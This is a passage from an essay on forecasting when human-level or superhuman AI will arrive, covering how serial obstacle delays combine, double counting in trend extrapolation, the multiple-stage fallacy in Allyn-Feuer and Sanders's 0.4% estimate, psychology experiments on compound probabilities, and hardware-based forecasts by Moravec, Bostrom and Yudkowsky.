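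In the same Epoch AI article, economic trends pointed to the full automation of remote work in about a decade, but the author expected the industry's growth to slow and gave a median of 20 years. That is a factor of two. Going from 80 years to 300 would take a factor of 3.75, nearly twice as large.

### Medians do not add

Real obstacles don't take exactly 100 years or nothing. Suppose each of four problems has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if nobody has solved it yet, the chance of a solution in the coming year is always the same. A hazard rate of 3.4% gives a median of 20 years. It is tempting to say that four such problems in series have a median of 80 years, but the median is about 106. The chance of solving all four within t years is

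1 − e<sup>−x</sup>(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t × ln 2 / 20

For t = 80 this comes to 30%. It is below 50% because a problem that goes well can take at most 20 years less than its median, while one that goes badly can take 60 or 100 years more. With more problems, at least one is more likely to go badly. The means do add, from 28.9 years for each problem to 115 years in total.

The running example is more extreme. Each obstacle has a 60% chance of adding nothing, so its median delay is zero, but the median total delay is 200 years when the obstacles are independent and in series. A forecaster who asks an expert on each obstacle for a "most likely" or "middle" delay and then adds the answers can be very far off. Adding the medians gives the correct median total if the delays rise and fall together, as they would if one underlying difficulty determined them all.

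If researchers work on the four 20-year problems in parallel, the median falls to 53 years, which is still well above 20 because all four must be solved. If the problems belong to four separate routes to the same goal, so that solving any one is enough, the median is only five years.

### Routes, effort and help from AI

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes several such routes. People might copy a human brain neuron by neuron, evolve a population of programs, or build a system that learns. Chalmers also mentions writing the program by hand, but doubts that will work. The date depends on which route succeeds first. A single route in the running example has a 52.5% chance of taking longer than 180 years. If there were a second route with the same 80-year trend and four independent obstacles of its own, the chance that both would take that long would be 0.525², or about 28%. The median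 would fall from 280 to 180 years. One route can also help another. Chalmers suggests that emulated brains on fast hardware might speed up the search for other methods.

Having several routes to superhuman AI helps less if they share obstacles. A ban on large computers, for example, would hinder all of them. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* says that new AI researchers also tend to work on similar things, often larger or slightly altered versions of existing ideas. A field can therefore grow much larger without exploring many more routes.

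People also move to wherever they are needed. Suppose there is one team for each of the four obstacles, and one team needs 100 years to overcome an obstacle that binds. If only one binds, all four teams can work on it and finish in 25 years, provided the work divides perfectly. If two bind, they take 50 years. When people can move this freely, the median falls to 130 years and the mean to 120. But few problems divide so well. *Views on when AGI comes* points out that more people can barely speed up work in which each step depends on the one before.

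The software engineer Steve Newman, who comments online as snewman, raises a related doubt about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. His model assumes that people move immediately to other work when AI takes over their tasks. Newman thinks the remaining work may be the hardest part, which only senior researchers can do, so most of the people freed up couldn't help with it.

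Davidson's short transition depends on AI speeding up the remaining research. In the running example, suppose that overcoming each binding obstacle makes AI useful enough to halve the time the next one takes. Four binding obstacles then add 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 years, or 187.5 instead of 400, and the total delay would stay below 200 years however many more obstacles there were. The median falls from 280 years to 230 and the mean from 240 to 198. However, the speedup begins only after the first obstacle is overcome, and Newman expects it to run into other limits, since more ideas don't by themselves supply more training data or computing power. The halving is only an assumption, and finding out how much AI already speeds up AI research would require measurement.

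### Counting the same obstacle twice

The researchers who produced a past trend met obstacles too. If future obstacles are similar and equally common, the trend already includes the delay they cause, and adding a delay for each would count it twice. The correct forecast is the trend plus the future delay, minus the delay already in the trend. If 40 of the 80 years in the example reflect obstacles like those on the forecaster's list, then with independent obstacles in series, the median falls from 280 to 240 years and the mean from 240 to 200.

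The correction is limited because an 80-year trend can't contain more than 80 years of delay. The four obstacles have an expected delay of 160 years, so the forecaster must believe that coming obstacles will cause at least twice as much delay as past ones did over the same amount of progress. The forecaster needs a reason for this belief.

In a discussion with a forecaster who worked at OpenAI, Newman invoked Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. The forecaster replied that the law applied fully to his shortest scenarios, which listed the parts that researchers still had to put together. His longer scenarios extended trends from projects that had already overrun, so they already included such delays. Newman agreed that the law doesn't apply to extrapolated curves. A general sense that things take longer is therefore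 a fair reason to add time to a plan, but not to a forecast extrapolated from a trend.

Whether an obstacle adds to the delay depends on whether it was already slowing progress when the trend was measured. Poor memory and clumsy robots were part of the reason Hanson's respondents reported only 5% progress in 20 years, so adding a delay for Brooks's list to Hanson's extrapolation would count those difficulties twice. A shortage of human-written training data, which Newman expects as AI nears human level, would be a new obstacle, because it doesn't slow progress until developers have used most of what exists. Regulation that starts only once AI looks dangerous would also be new.

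The answer also depends on what the trend measures. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* discusses a forecast of when developers can afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way for the system to make a huge number of attempts at the task it has to learn. Adding delays to the forecast is legitimate because a curve of computing costs includes none of these steps, whereas a curve of what AI systems can do would already reflect much of the difficulty.

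### Chalmers's classes of obstacle

Few published lists of obstacles include the numbers this arithmetic needs. Chalmers's is one of the most careful, and it assigns neither years nor probabilities to individual obstacles. He asked what could prevent an intelligence explosion from reaching superintelligence, a level far above the best humans. Structural obstacles would break the chain in which each machine designs a better one. Correlation obstacles would let one ability, such as programming, grow without improving the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems. Manifestation obstacles would stop people or machines from using abilities they have. Some of these come from circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources, and others from motives, as when people don't want more intelligent machines or act to prevent them.

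Many of these obstacles would block the outcome entirely rather than delay it. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations followed, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. With a steady 10% gain per generation, machines would be a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. Adding a century to the forecast would misrepresent the difference, because with diminishing gains machines would never reach that level. Chalmers thinks a 10% gain would more likely lead to larger gains. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that such growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers doesn't overcome the case for doubt. His argument is against rapid growth, so it leaves open whether far more intelligent machines would come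 slowly or not at all.

The obstacles are not independent either. Chalmers calls the structural ones overlapping. Obstacles of circumstance or motive can arise before human-level AI, between human-level and superhuman AI, or between superhuman AI and superintelligence. These stages come one after another, but a single war could halt progress at any of them. Diminishing returns among superhuman machines, however, would not delay the first human-level one.

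Chalmers considered motivational obstacles the most likely. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed, but did not think them very likely, since resisting technology and market forces is politically hard. Chalmers had discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Such rivalry would favour speed, because it could reduce public reluctance, legal limits and shortages of money all at once.

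Chalmers qualified each step of his argument with the words "absent defeaters". Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard him speak, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this sets aside anything that might get in the way. But Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean only what keeps people or machines from using their abilities, so structural obstacles still count against his argument. Pigliucci's complaint is fair when applied to dates, though, because a forecast that assumes no war and no prevention leaves out delays that the real date will include.

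Chalmers also said that human-level AI would come "before long", which he defined as within centuries. He chose centuries as a cautious outer limit. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Prinz (2013) mistook the outer limit for an estimate and concluded that superintelligence would not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

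### Three reasons for long timelines

In 2021 Barnett argued for long timelines, giving three reasons he thought forecasters had left out. First, most technologies take decades to go from invention to wide use. Second, people overrate how general an AI system's abilities are, as researchers did in the 1950s and 1960s when they expected a machine that mastered chess to master much else. Third, regulation slows things down, as it has with nuclear power. He concluded that it was hard to see transformative AI arriving within 50 years, and that even on optimistic assumptions these effects would add a few decades.

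One reader replied that the reasons apply to almost any technology, including smartphones, 3D printing and reusable rockets, and that nobody would forecast the same 50 years for all of them. The same argument made 40 years earlier would also have put transformative AI about ten years after the reply. The reader accepted that each reason pushed the date later, but thought that together they added about five years and that a list of reasons for earlier dates would be just as long.

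A person who said in 1981 that transformative AI was at least 50 years away had not been proved wrong by 2021, so the example of 40 years earlier is weaker than it sounds. The rest of the reply holds up better, because an argument that gives the same wait for every technology, whenever someone makes it, does not measure how far away any of them is. Barnett answered that he had meant to supply some missing evidence, not a full forecast, and had deliberately left out arguments that other forecasters already took into account. Leaving them out is a fair way to avoid double counting, but his answer supports a later date, not a wait of 50 years. Another reader agreed about slow adoption and regulation but added only about five years for them, to an estimate that already made some allowance for such effects.

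The three reasons also depend on one another. The decades that past technologies took to spread already include regulatory delays, so adding a full delay for adoption and another for regulation counts some of that time twice. A reader compared truly general AI to a highly skilled immigrant, who can find work in weeks because employers don't have to reorganise anything. If AI turns out to be general, then, much of the adoption delay may disappear too. Barnett later replied that large companies would still wait for a long record of reliability before letting AI run anything important, as regulators have done with driverless cars.

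Slow adoption and rules on the use of AI delay the economic effects of human-level AI more than its arrival. Barnett thought the date of those effects was the relevant one, since people can still influence a technology until it is in wide use. But much of his list of obstacles doesn't apply to a forecast of when superhuman AI first exists.

He soon revised his own figures. In *Updating my AI timelines*, at the end of 2022, he expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years, down from 20. His median date for transformative AI was by then about 2047, allowing for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong. Without these allowances, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039. Together, the obstacles he still counted therefore moved his date by less than a decade. He has since said he no longer agrees with some of what he wrote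 about generality, though he still thinks people underrate regulation.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records a later discussion between Barnett and Ege Erdil, both then at Epoch AI, about when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years. Erdil's was 30 to 35 years or more, and his reasons included AI's slow progress on acting independently, common sense and physical tasks.

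## Is it fair to multiply the odds of every step?

Instead of adding up delays, a forecaster can pick a year, list everything that has to happen by then, and multiply the chances. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the fullest worked example, and it puts the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders is an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges had started with estimates of about 10% to 45%.

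The contest rules defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour, which is more than about 90% of the world's workers earn. The $25 had to cover computing, a share of the training costs, and a robot body if the job needed one. They also required the systems to be in large-scale use by 2043.

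This is a much harder target than superhuman AI. A machine that outthinks every expert but costs $1,000 an hour doesn't meet the definition, and neither does a cheap one that can't do manual work. The chance that superhuman AI will exist by 2043 must therefore be higher than the 0.4% estimated for this target.

### The ten steps

Each percentage in the table assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded. The first and last columns of figures come from the paper. The middle column shows what happens if every step is half as likely to fail.

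| Step | By 2043 | By 2043, with half the chance of failure | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 70% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 58% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 73% | 99% |
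| Regulation doesn't delay AI past the date | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| AI systems don't cause such a delay | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 97.5% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **12%** | **41%** |

The 60% estimate for algorithms reflects how slowly AI had mastered easier jobs. By 2023, after years of heavy investment, it had not replaced taxi drivers or radiologists, and researchers still couldn't make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl or eat.

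The second step is about how long training takes. People learn most jobs by trying, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef that adjusts its technique after every soufflé can't make a hundred of them faster than a human chef can. If AI with human learning ability appeared in the late 2030s and needed 20 or 30 years of such practice, it would miss the deadline.

The figures for war, pandemics and depression are the chances that these events won't delay AI past the deadline, not the chances that they won't happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. They gave such a war a 75% chance of pushing AI past the deadline, so the overall chance of a delay from war is 30%.

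The product is very sensitive to small changes that all go the same way. Adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a limit of 100%, raises it from 0.4% to 2.3%. Halving every chance of failure raises it to 12%, thirty times the original figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that it is hard to get even to 10%. They suggest doubling all the software and hardware estimates and ruling out any deliberate slowdown as an "extreme set of assumptions" that only just gets there. Those changes actually give 14%, but someone moderately more hopeful than they are about every step would get nearly the same result. The low total therefore holds only if they were not slightly too pessimistic throughout.

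### Where the multiplication can go wrong

The method relies on the chain rule of probability. For three events it reads

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the upright bar means "given". The rule holds for any events, whether or not they influence one another, so nobody can object to the multiplication as such. What it gives is the chance that everything on the list happens. This equals the chance of the outcome only if the outcome requires every step on the list and nothing else.

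The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the ways people misuse the rule. Jeff Kaufman quotes his account in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people estimate the probability of each step as things look today, when they should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Even those who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds far less than seeing one would. People also treat steps as essential when there are ways around them. They favour middling probabilities too, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely, which tempts sceptics to add more.

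Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 in the later stages rather than a candidate who had already survived the earlier ones.

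Multiplying the odds of each stage can greatly understate the chance of passing them all, as an invented case shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is 80% likely to be weak, with a 40% chance of passing each of six stages, and 20% likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at each. Before the first stage, the candidate's chance of passing any one stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the candidate's actual chance of passing all six is 11%, because a strong candidate has a 53% chance of doing so. A candidate who passes the first five is very likely strong, and has an 87% chance at the sixth.

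### Does the AI chain make these mistakes?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the Silver case and say they avoided his error. For example, they assumed that a world close to cheap AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also point out that success can make later steps harder, a fair point that Yudkowsky's account leaves out. If one country were about to automate most work, its rivals would have more reason to attack, and governments would have more reason to regulate.

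Even so, their estimate for chips and power doesn't fully account for the cost step. They gave equal weight to seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. (A wafer is a disc that yields about 50 large AI chips.) The highest levels come from training runs that would cost about $700 billion each, even after all the expected savings. In this part of the paper, they assume that one such run supports about a billion hours of work, so training alone would add $700 to the cost of each hour. An AI that expensive would already have failed the $25 test. On their assumptions about chips, the same applies to any need of 100 million wafers or more. Removing those three levels and averaging the other four raises the estimate for this step from 46% to 79%.

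The odds of several other steps depend on when the algorithms arrive. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders agreed that training time would be no obstacle if AGI already existed, and that it becomes a bigger one the later AGI comes. The paper likewise advises readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the risks of war, pandemic and depression. Early success at the first step would improve the odds of most later steps. The authors assumed that success, if it came at all, would probably come in the last five years before the deadline, which keeps all these odds low.

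A critic in the same discussion objected that a strong result on one step can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can do more with a clumsy robot. The critic compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring every one of them to be above average. If the quantities are independent and each varies symmetrically around its own average, the correct answer is one half, but this method gives one in 32.

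Sanders replied that the paper uses conditional probabilities. This doesn't answer the objection, because the conditional probabilities in the critic's example are also one half each, and multiplying them still gives one in 32. The paper allows for such trade-offs within the cost step, where efficient software can make up for slow hardware progress, but not between most of the other steps. It does invite readers to set any step they consider unnecessary to 100%. Doing that for robots raises the total to 0.7%.

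### Kaufman's reply and the test of 2100

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the odds that cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Kaufman had multiplied the odds of each step, and Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He also saw only one serious route to revival, scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what odds would persuade him to sign up, so he had not been looking for reasons to say no.

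Kaufman accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that it is very hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough and that people should therefore take such forecasts less seriously. His first version also had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing.

He still thinks the method is good, and says that judging it would take far more than two examples. He mentions the success of the conversion funnel, in which a business multiplies the share of people who pass each stage on the way to a purchase. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can get its conditional probabilities by counting how many people reach each stage and how many go on. AI forecasters have no such data on how often cheap robots follow the invention of human-level algorithms.

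To check that their framework didn't always produce small numbers, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied it to 2100 and got 41%. With more than 70 years available, there is time to train AI slowly, build factories and recover from a war. The result shows that a long list of steps doesn't always lead to a tiny probability, but it doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 were right, because a bias that matters a lot for steps rated at 40% or 16% matters little for steps rated at 95%.

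The 41% also matters for the choice between 80 and 300 years. It is the chance these two sceptics gave that by 2100, fewer than 80 years after they wrote, AI would do most of the world's work, including manual work, for less than $25 an hour. They don't give a median, but if the probability keeps rising after 2100, it should reach 50% much closer to the 80-year date than to the 300-year one.

### Experiments on splitting events

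Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend multiplication as a way to correct intuition, which they think underrates the combined effect of many requirements. Psychologists have found this bias in simple gambles. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), people chose between bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Another was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time, a 48% chance. Most people preferred the seven-draw bet.

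Participants also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, even though the bet had a 52% chance of winning. According to the paper, people therefore tend to overestimate the odds that several individually likely steps will all happen, and to underestimate the odds that at least one of several unlikely routes will work.

Dividing an event into parts causes a different problem. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people judge how likely an event is from its description, so it seems more likely when the description names its parts. In one experiment, they asked Stanford students to estimate the likely cause of death of a randomly chosen American who had died the previous year. The students put natural causes at 58% on average. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and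 other natural causes separately, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Listing unnatural causes separately raised their total from 32% to 53%.

People also tend to underestimate the causes a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start. Participants who saw the full list attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a list without three of the main causes, which should have raised that share to 46.8%, but they put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

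The experiments suggest that both ways of asking about AI are biased. Someone asked only "Will this happen by 2043?" will probably give too little weight to chip shortages and wars, while someone who goes through a list of ten ways it could fail will probably give failure too much weight in total. The paper's critic pointed out that war is one of many things that could change the date, and that a balanced list would also include those that could bring it forward.

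Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an example of this effect in an appendix. They describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and suggest that 2 in 22, or 9%, could serve as a neutral starting estimate. They admit that someone who listed two futures without it and 20 with it could defend 91% in the same way.

### The same mistake in reverse

People who expect AI soon can go wrong in the opposite direction by listing many routes to it. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. If each route really has a 5% chance, that falls to 40%. If all ten also depend on the same missing idea, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance that any works is only 5%.

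Chalmers's list of routes to human-level AI could mislead a reader in this way, although he doesn't multiply any odds. People rarely put numbers on such lists. More often they say there are many ways it could happen and let the listener assume a high probability. This makes the mistake harder to catch than in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who published every number.

### How the estimates look in late 2026

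**Running costs.** The 16% estimate for costs is the lowest in the chain and looks too low. It depends on how much computing a human-level AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. Matching that would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023. They then gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels of computing need, from at most a hundred-thousandth of a brain to at least a hundred thousand brains. They expected hardware to become roughly ten to a hundred times cheaper to use.

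Several combinations in their grid of possible computing needs and hardware prices cost almost exactly $25 an hour, and the 16% excludes all of them. Counting them as affordable raises the estimate to 26%. Because the ten levels are equally likely, each tenfold cut in the computing that AI needs adds ten percentage points. In an earlier report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is five factors of ten lower. Using her figure would by itself raise the 16% to 66%.

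Existing language models suggest that the computing power needed is at the low end. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and running it takes about two operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word. At 50 pieces a second, it needs less than 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. A model that needed 500 times as many would still fall within the lowest of the ten levels.

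If human-level AI develops out of present language models, 10% is too little for the lowest level, even though GPT-3 couldn't do most jobs and a more capable system might need to reason at length, run many copies at once or process video all day. The critic made a similar point about vision, where machines match people on many tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing that the paper attributes to the visual part of the brain.

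**Learning speed.** The 40% estimate looks too low for desk work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that training AI on a huge collection of recorded human activity was a remote prospect for the open-ended tasks that make up many jobs. Language models have since become good at translation and routine research by learning mainly from existing text, without decades of sequential practice. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model and combine what they learn.

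Sanders replied that contact with the real world is slow and expensive, and that driving programs had learned more slowly than teenagers. That still holds for physical work. Hassabis also lists continuous learning among the unsolved problems, and AI would need it for jobs that people learn as they go. The estimate may therefore be about right for the full definition, which covers nearly all work.

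**Chips and power.** Early evidence favours a higher figure. When the paper came out, Nvidia was selling chips to data centres at a rate of about $16 billion a year, and the authors called its 50% annual growth "blistering". In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion, which would have taken almost five years to reach at 50% growth. Part of the rise came from higher prices, so the number of wafers grew more slowly than revenue. Still, the authors had given only a 50% chance to wafer production growing by 36% a year for 15 years.

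Power supply has also grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. They assumed the world adds about 150 gigawatts of solar capacity each year, but in 2024 it added about 600. However, solar panels produce around a fifth of their capacity on average, and data centres need steady power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried most about supplying 10 to 100 gigawatts to a few enormous sites, and nobody has yet built one that large.

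The 60% estimate for algorithms looks somewhat low, although it could still prove right. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which weakens one of the paper's main examples of slow progress. The paper did say that commercial success for self-driving cars within the decade would not be surprising. Reliability, which it described as the hardest part, remains a problem.

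It is too early to judge the 60% estimate for robots. In the paper's calculation, a $200,000 robot lasting 20,000 hours would cost $10 an hour, leaving $15 an hour for computing. Price may be less of an obstacle than quantity, because factories would have to make about 40 million robots a year for robots to do most of the physical share of a tenth of the world's work.

The estimates for regulation, war and other disruptions are mostly untested. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. No such conflict occurred, but that was the more likely outcome anyway. If the 40% risk of a severe war was spread evenly over the period to 2042, the remaining risk is about 34%, and the chance of avoiding a delay from war rises from 70% to 74%.

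Forecasters who consider an easier target give much higher odds. The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply about 20% by 2039, but on a definition that leaves out most physical work, allows five times the human cost and doesn't require large-scale use. Removing robots and mass production from the 2043 chain of odds and allowing $125 an hour raises its estimate to about 2%. The difference in definitions therefore explains a factor of about six, leaving a roughly tenfold gap.

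A rough revision of the chain narrows that gap. Suppose learning speed gets 70% and the cost step gets 46%, a figure that counts the borderline cases and assumes AI needs a hundredth of the computing. With 79% for chips and power, 74% for war and the other six steps unchanged, the product is just under 4%. Also raising algorithms to 80% brings it to about 5%. These replacements are judgements, and they still leave out most of the ways success at one step would help with the next. Transformative AGI by 2043 remains unlikely under the paper's demanding definition, but 0.4% appears too low by a factor of ten or more.

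## What happens when past hardware trends set the date?

A forecaster who adds delays to a date 80 years away needs a reason for starting at 80. Often the reason is the growth of computing power. Such forecasts follow a recipe: choose an amount of computing that should be enough for human-level AI, extend the past growth curve until it reaches that amount, and read off the year. If computing power doubles every d years, then

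wait = d × log<sub>2</sub>(threshold / computing power today)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 53 times in 80 years, growing by a factor of about 10<sup>16</sup>.

Errors in the doubling time change the forecast much more than errors in the threshold. At 1.5 years per doubling, a tenfold higher threshold adds 3.3 doublings, or five years. The threshold would have to be 10<sup>44</sup> times higher to turn 80 years into 300. A longer doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so the 53 doublings in the 80-year forecast take about 300 years if each takes 5.6 years. In practice, a hardware forecast reaches centuries only if growth slows a great deal.

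### The trend date as an anchor

People estimating a number tend to start from one at hand and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In a classic experiment that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

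A trend date such as "80 years" can act as an anchor too. Suppose a forecaster expects obstacles to add 160 years. The forecast is 240 years if it starts from 80, but 190 if it starts from a trend that points to 30. A forecaster who concentrates on the obstacles may never recheck the starting number. A hardware trend is more informative than a number from a wheel of fortune, but how much more depends on how well computing power predicts what AI can do.

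### Moravec's threshold

The roboticist Hans Moravec made some of the best-known early forecasts from hardware trends. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounts finding in the early 1970s that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec set out to calculate the brain's computing power and work out when researchers would have as much.

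| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | What would supply them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories make | in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | A $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10<sup>14</sup> | A $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

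Moravec's threshold for human equivalence rose a hundredfold, and his predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to 2030. On his chart, the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold each decade, so the higher threshold explains only about ten years of the change. Most of the rest is because he had stopped expecting anyone to spend billions. As late as 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that the millionfold gap between computers and brains could close in ten years, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

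Moravec's later thresholds start from the retina, because scientists understand it better than most of the nervous system. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. In the 1980s he had scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume and got a tenth of that. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain computes about as efficiently as the retina.

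In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that supercomputers costing $10 million would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second before 2010, and that personal computers costing $1,000 would match them by 2030. The choice of budget moves the date by 20 years. In a 1998 exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts online, Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one. If it depends on the typical one, Hanson pointed out, people could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the others.

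Both of the book's hardware forecasts came true early. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers and passed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for about $6 million. By 2017, a $700 graphics card could match that speed. Nobody had built human-level AI by either date. One reason is that Moravec's threshold covers only running a mind, not training it. A computer at that speed would need more than 300 years to perform the 10<sup>23</sup> operations used to train GPT-3.

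### Bostrom's first third of the century

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He took Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second as a lower bound on the brain's computing power. His upper bound was 10<sup>17</sup>, which he got by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounding.

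The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Bostrom calculated that if speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers passed both bounds within those ranges. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower bound in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the upper bound of 10<sup>17</sup> in 2018.

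The software was harder to predict. Bostrom offered a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy its basic principles. He doubted that backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by working backwards from its errors, would be practical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 650,000 neurons trained by backpropagation, won a major contest by a wide margin, and today's language models learn the same way. Bostrom was about right on when a workable learning method would appear but wrong about which one, and he could not have predicted either from the hardware trend.

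He also thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, had little predictive power beyond about 15 years. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined a case for the early date without endorsing it, and that he considered superintelligence by 2033 less than 50% likely.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, imagines arguing with Moravec and later forecasters, and tells them that setting a date from hardware trends never works. He says that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Available computing power rises and the requirement falls as knowledge grows, so the two should eventually meet, but nobody knows enough about the requirement to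 say when.

Yudkowsky compares the recipe to a forecast based on electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he thinks they use computation just as differently. The analogy goes too far, because more computation has improved language models fairly regularly and more electricity alone would not. But it explains how engineers could meet Moravec's threshold without getting the result Moravec expected.

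Yudkowsky is unfair to Moravec, however. His dialogue has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, but in *Mind Children* that is only the date for the supercomputer. Critics have pointed out that the relevant section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, a date still to come. Moravec's 1978 forecast would have been a better example of failure, although it assumed a large project that nobody funded.

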